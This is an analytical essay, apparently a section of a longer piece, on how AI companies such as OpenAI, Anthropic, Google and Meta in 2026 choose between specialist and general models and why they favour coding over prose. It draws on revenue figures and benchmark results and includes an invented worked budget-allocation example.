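When the router sends 90% of coding requests to the right specialist, the two specialists together complete 77% of all coding requests, more than the generalist does. If it sends fewer than 80% correctly, the generalist completes more, even though the coding specialist is the strongest model at coding. These numbers are invented, but they show that a specialist's value depends on the router as well as the model.

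Some requests don't suit any single specialist. A customer might ask an agent to find out why some bills were wrong, fix the billing program and write an apology to the people affected. The coding model may write a poor letter, and the writing model may not understand the fault. The product can divide the work between them, but then the second model needs an accurate account of what the first one did. The Qwen team combined its specialists into a single coding model partly to avoid this kind of arrangement.

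A newer generalist can also overtake an older specialist on some kinds of coding. Qwen3-Coder-480B, the Qwen team's previous leading coding model, has six times as many parameters as the general Qwen3-Next. Yet Qwen3-Next beat it on all six tests of short programs, code reasoning and competition programming, including LiveCodeBench, where it scored 51.8% against the specialist's 44.9%. The specialist still won four of the five tests of practical programming, database queries and code editing, including Aider Polyglot, where it led by 7.5 points.

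Composer 2 had the same problem within two months. On the harder version of CursorBench published with Composer 2.5, Composer 2 scored 52.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at its default effort, and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. A specialist that competes on quality therefore needs repeated investment, but one that competes mainly on price can stay useful for longer, as the customers asking for a new Composer suggest.

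### Why OpenAI reunited its models

In early 2026, OpenAI had separate general and coding lines, but the coding line was already becoming more general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes a model that combined the coding skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* gives a reason for this. Customers could use the model for presentations and spreadsheets as well as programs, and OpenAI presented it as a step toward "a single, general-purpose agent". An agent that builds a sales dashboard, for instance, needs to write code, understand the figures and explain them to a manager, so separating those skills can make the job harder.

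OpenAI used the version number 5.3 for its coding model but not for its general reasoning line, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*. The two lines merged in the next release, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model included the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex and improved on work with documents and other software. Romain Huet, who leads OpenAI's work with developers, later confirmed that the company had not had a separate coding line since GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*.

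Cursor's tests suggest that coding did not get worse. With Cursor's agent software, GPT-5.4 beat the older coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, by 4.8 points on CursorBench, 2.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1.7 on Terminal-Bench. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.3-Codex led on Terminal-Bench, at 77.3% against 75.1%. That test has 89 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks and could easily be chance.

OpenAI kept some specialists after removing others. In June 2026, Vaughan still listed GPT-5.3-Codex for deep software engineering and a faster version, Codex-Spark, for nearly instant edits. Codex-Spark handled only text and was available only to Pro subscribers. A faster model can be worth keeping even when the main one codes better, because a programmer making many small changes may prefer a quick answer to the best possible one.

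Cursor made a similar choice but built its specialist first. It then added a broader model for difficult work and kept the specialist as the cheaper option. At both companies, the case for a separate model rests more on cost and speed than on higher peak coding skill.

GPT-5.4's results don't prove that combining the lines made it better at coding. It was also a newer model, and OpenAI may have improved its pretraining, data or RL. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train a coding-only version of GPT-5.4 with the same resources and compare the two.

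## How do companies choose which skills to favour?

Even a company that sells a single general model has to decide how much data, computing power and staff time to devote to each skill. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all made coding and agent work among their top priorities. Businesses pay well for these skills, and a better coding model also helps the company build its next model. The commercial case for good prose is weaker, though agents that write to customers and colleagues may strengthen it.

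### Dividing a fixed budget

A company gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar it spends on each skill brings the same value. If the last dollar spent on coding brought more value than the last dollar spent on writing, the company could gain by moving some money from writing to coding.

The following example is invented. A company has 10 units to divide between coding (c) and writing (w). Spending c units on coding improves it by ln(1 + c), so early spending helps a lot and later spending helps less. Writing improves in the same way, but the company values an improvement in coding three times as much:

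total value = 3 × ln(1 + c) + ln(1 + w)

A little more spending on coding is worth 3 / (1 + c) per unit, and a little more on writing is worth 1 / (1 + w). At the start these values are 3 and 1, so the company spends only on coding. After 2 units, further spending on coding is worth 3 / 3 = 1, the same as the first spending on writing. From then on, the company keeps the two values equal by spending three units on coding for every one on writing. The remaining 8 units add 6 to coding and 2 to writing, so coding gets 8 in total and writing gets 2.

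| Coding budget | Writing budget | Value from coding | Value from writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 | 7.19 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.59 | 1.10 | 7.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.24 | 1.39 | 7.62 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.38 | 1.79 | 7.17 |

With a budget of 2 or less, writing gets nothing even though the company values it, so a small budget can be enough to cause neglect. With a budget of 30, writing would get 7 units, a slightly larger share than before. The relative values matter too. If coding became 11 times as valuable as writing, writing would get nothing even from a budget of 10.

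The best division changes if coding training also harms writing. Suppose each unit of coding lowers the writing improvement by 0.125. The company should then spend 7 units on coding and 3 on writing, because at that point further coding is worth 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, the same as further writing. Writing improves by ln(4) − 7 × 0.125, or about 0.51, which is less than half the 1.10 it gained when coding did no harm, even though the company now spends 50% more on it. With a budget of only 1.5, the company would still put everything into coding, and writing would end up 0.19 below where it started.

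### What makes a skill valuable to a developer?

Revenue is the most visible reason to favour coding. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which companies file before selling shares on an American stock exchange, is dated 26 October. The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The table shows Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period. The figures up to April come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the last comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

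| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion |
| December 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion |

Claude Code had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's total. That share understates the importance of coding, because programmers also use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools. Run-rate figures can mislead when sales change quickly, and Futurum Group warns against comparing them directly with the revenue that most listed software companies report.

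Office workers who don't write code bring in less money. Employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each one who uses Claude through a company subscription, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But programmers aren't the heaviest users everywhere. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI models, quotes a leaked recording in which a manager at the consulting firm Accenture says that non-engineers were driving much of its token use. One of their expensive habits was converting PDF files into plain text, so heavy use by office workers doesn't necessarily mean demand for better prose.

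Rivals' products also affect what a skill is worth. A small improvement in coding can be very valuable if it stops customers from leaving, but almost worthless if a competitor is far ahead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, credits Claude Code with 54% of the enterprise coding market. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while the cost of switching to another product lasts longer. If so, a company that leads briefly in coding can keep many of the customers it wins.

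Skills also differ in how much it costs a developer to check success, and good prose, unlike working code, has no verifiable reward. In the budget example, suppose the company values writing as much as before but must spend twice as much for the same improvement, so that the gain from writing is ln(1 + w/2). The company then does best by spending only 1.25 units on writing instead of 2, and writing improves by 0.49 instead of 1.10.

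Coding is also useful to AI developers themselves, who write a lot of code. In August 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic produced 80% of its code with Claude Code, and that OpenAI had used its Sol model to cut the cost of running its models by 20%. By October, the share at Anthropic had risen to 90%, according to the title of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results. The saving at OpenAI is more direct evidence, since lower running costs free computing power for other work.

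On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A developer that believes this should value coding well above what customers pay for it.

Progress in coding can eventually benefit other skills. In the example, if better coding models made the next year's budget go 20% further, the company would have the equivalent of 12 units. It would spend 9.5 on coding and 2.5 on writing, so writing would get more than the year before. This benefit comes late, and only if the company doesn't start to value coding more in the meantime.

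### OpenAI's refocusing in 2026

OpenAI spent much of 2025 launching different kinds of products, including the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas, and shopping features in ChatGPT. Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups", according to *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Current and former employees told the Journal that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice, and that the company's direction was hard to follow.

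In March 2026, Simo told staff at a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, she called Anthropic's success with businesses and programmers a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI had to get productivity right, especially for business customers. Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which projects to cut back. Simo said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January.

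OpenAI was probably still the larger business at the time. Asplund, in *Why Sora failed*, estimates its annualised revenue for February at $25 billion, twice the level of a year earlier. Anthropic's was $14 billion that month, but it had grown fourteenfold in 14 months. The comparison mixes an outside estimate with a company's own figure, but the gap in growth is too large for that to matter much.

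On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had reached first place in Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025 but failed to keep its audience. OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computing (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Earlier press reports had suggested that video generation would move into ChatGPT, but OpenAI ruled that out and also stopped trying to handle purchases for shoppers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The app and website closed on 26 April, and access for software developers ended on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

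OpenAI's public announcement was four sentences long, so most explanations of the closure come from outsiders. Asplund writes that OpenAI was moving Sora's graphics processors to coding and business products to compete with Claude Code. This account fits Simo's instructions to staff, but it doesn't show how much computing power moved or whether it went to training models or to serving customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI plot twist*, reports speculation that videos cost too much to make for users unlikely to subscribe, and suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid legal trouble over deepfakes and copyright. According to press reports, the closure also ended a deal made in December, in which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let Sora use its characters.

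Closing Sora is also only indirect evidence about the skills of OpenAI's language models. Sora was a separate video model, so ending it didn't make GPT-5.4 worse at anything. It freed computing power that OpenAI could use for coding, but Sora's research team moved to simulating physical environments for robotics, a long-term project that has little to do with selling coding tools. Altman's admission about GPT-5.2's writing is better evidence of a choice between skills within one model.

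OpenAI made an exception to its new discipline in April, when it bought a popular technology podcast in a deal that Simo led, as Palazzolo reported for The Information. But coding remained the priority. On 9 July, OpenAI launched a coding-focused "superapp", whose early stages Simo had led. The same day, Simo told staff that she would leave her full-time role for health reasons and become a part-time adviser, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI* (2026).

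By late 2026, OpenAI was again building products for individuals. On 29 September it launched Dots, personal agents that can draft emails, answer questions from colleagues and fill in documents. At first only paying customers could use them. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes them as focused on work. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday". Siegler (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* that the product seemed split between work and play.

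Altman said the launch was limited because Dots needed a lot of computing and OpenAI wanted to learn how people used them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient models for the change. American Plus subscribers also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them. With Wallet, OpenAI returned to handling purchases about eight months after giving it up.

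The budget example predicts this when a company can do more with the same computing. Products below the cut-off in March became worth funding by December. But Dots also need fewer resources than Sora, which needed its own model for video generation. An agent that searches websites and fills in an insurance form uses tools over many steps, as a coding agent does, so training for one can help the other.

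### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic took on fewer projects than OpenAI and focused on coding and business customers. The Decoder reports that, as of March 2026, the company had deliberately avoided generating images, audio and video. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and followed in January 2026 with a preview of Cowork, an agent for office work such as reading files and operating business software. According to the filing, people adopted Cowork faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product.

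Anthropic therefore used coding as a way into other work. Coding agents and agents for other work need many of the same skills, and Cowork works partly through code that the user never sees. But Anthropic still depends on coding, and PitchBook warns that if business spending on coding stops growing or spreads across specialised tools, the company's revenue could narrow before it has found other sources.

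Customers can respond quickly to rivals, and Anthropic's summer may be an example. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, more than it had earned in the whole first half of the year. Mowshowitz nevertheless calls this a slowdown and attributes it partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. These are an outsider's explanations, and we can't tell from the revenue figures whether weaker models or a seasonal dip in demand caused the slowdown. If he is right about the models, good benchmark scores were not enough to satisfy users, because Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 4.7 on almost every test in Anthropic's main table.

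Google covers more kinds of product. On 2 September 2026, it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did well on some coding tests, and a cybersecurity version, while still training a larger model, Gemini 4, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). It also makes a video model, Veo. Asplund argues that OpenAI's retreat leaves video largely to Google and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because their other businesses generate plenty of cash.

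That explanation is an inference, but it matches the budget example, in which a richer company funds skills that a poorer one drops. But a large budget doesn't prevent uneven development. Google's May 2025 update to Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured programming, and scores on most other tests slipped. Google released a broader improvement a month later, so it had the means to correct the imbalance.

Meta turned to coding later, with Muse Spark 1.2, an update released on 5 August 2026 alongside a coding agent called Muse Code. In the announcement, quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026), Meta says it greatly increased the computing used to train the model on coding tasks and trained the model and the agent together. The tasks included writing whole software projects and "auto-research". Meta also says the model "maintains its strength in other key areas like general agents".

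The test results only partly match that description:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.2 | 82.9 | Meta |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 53.0 | 59.3 | Meta |
| Intelligence Index (average of many tests) | 53.2 | about 56.8 | Artificial Analysis |

Meta's scores come from *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026), and the index figures come from the agency Tenten. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for agent work and coding. The agent index rose by about 9.6 points and the coding index by less than one, so an update aimed at coding seems to have helped most with agent work.

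There are at least two possible reasons for this. Long coding tasks may have taught the model to use tools and keep track of a plan, skills that help with any agent work. Or the coding gain may be concentrated in Muse Code, the software Meta trained the model to work with. The overall index rose, so there is no sign of a broad decline, but in its promise about other strengths Meta mentioned general agents and not conversation or prose.

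Meta's prices also show how much it wants data from programmers. The standard price is $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products pay only $0.10 and $0.20. For a task with 500,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, that lowers the cost from about $0.69 to $0.05. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen the discount. Their data can make the next model better at coding, which attracts more programmers and produces more data, while skills that few customers use don't get this help.

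Meta's investment in coding also serves its consumer business. Its personal agent, Muse, is free, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September with further improvements in coding and agent work, Wang said the changes would help with personal agents that work around the clock. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page describes the model as trained for agent work and optimised for coding.

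### Does anyone pay for better prose?

In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that no developer is willing to give up any mathematics or coding ability for slightly better writing, because other uses of AI make more money. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose but was slow and uneconomical, so OpenAI soon withdrew it.

Several of Lambert's other reasons concern how companies train their models:

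- Developers train for helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other goals at once, so style has to compete with goals that are easier to measure.
- They tune the model for an average user, which removes the quirks that give writing a voice.
- They often pay the people who create training data per item, which discourages slow reading and complicated answers.
- They train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, while much of the best writing takes a clear position.

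Most users also want to get information quickly, and as agents spread, people will never read most of the text models produce. Lambert says literary prose would make the models worse for most of his uses. He still thinks a company could build a model for writing without enormous expense, but it would have to redo all of post-training.

One reply is that communication is part of nearly every task. Altman has similarly said that even a model built for coding should write well. An agent that repairs a program has to explain the change to the person who approves it. When the journalist Casey Newton tested Dots, his agent drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. A confusing email could cause as much trouble as a wrong calculation. As companies sell more such agents, clear writing becomes part of a product that businesses already pay for.

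Lambert and Altman are partly talking about different skills. The reply gives a company good reason to train for short, accurate and well-organised messages, and Cursor already rewards clear communication in its coding model. A company has much less reason to train for a distinctive voice, a good short story or a chapter that stays coherent over 20 pages unless customers want those things specifically.

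The withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that customers won't pay for good writing, because it doesn't show how many would pay for equally good prose from a cheaper model. Kimi K2 is popular among people who care about creative writing, which suggests some demand, and Lambert believes Moonshot put careful work into it. Neither case shows how much revenue better writing would bring.

Lambert's argument also assumes that improving a model's writing would make it somewhat worse at coding. The budget example shows why that loss might be small. Moving one unit from coding to writing, from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3, lowers the total value only from 7.69 to 7.62, while writing improves by about a quarter. A company that refuses this trade must value the two skills differently. It may expect customers to choose whichever model codes best, so that falling slightly behind a rival would lose many of them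 at once. That fear is reasonable after OpenAI's experience with Anthropic, and it would lead a company to put coding ahead of prose even if its leaders wanted better writing.
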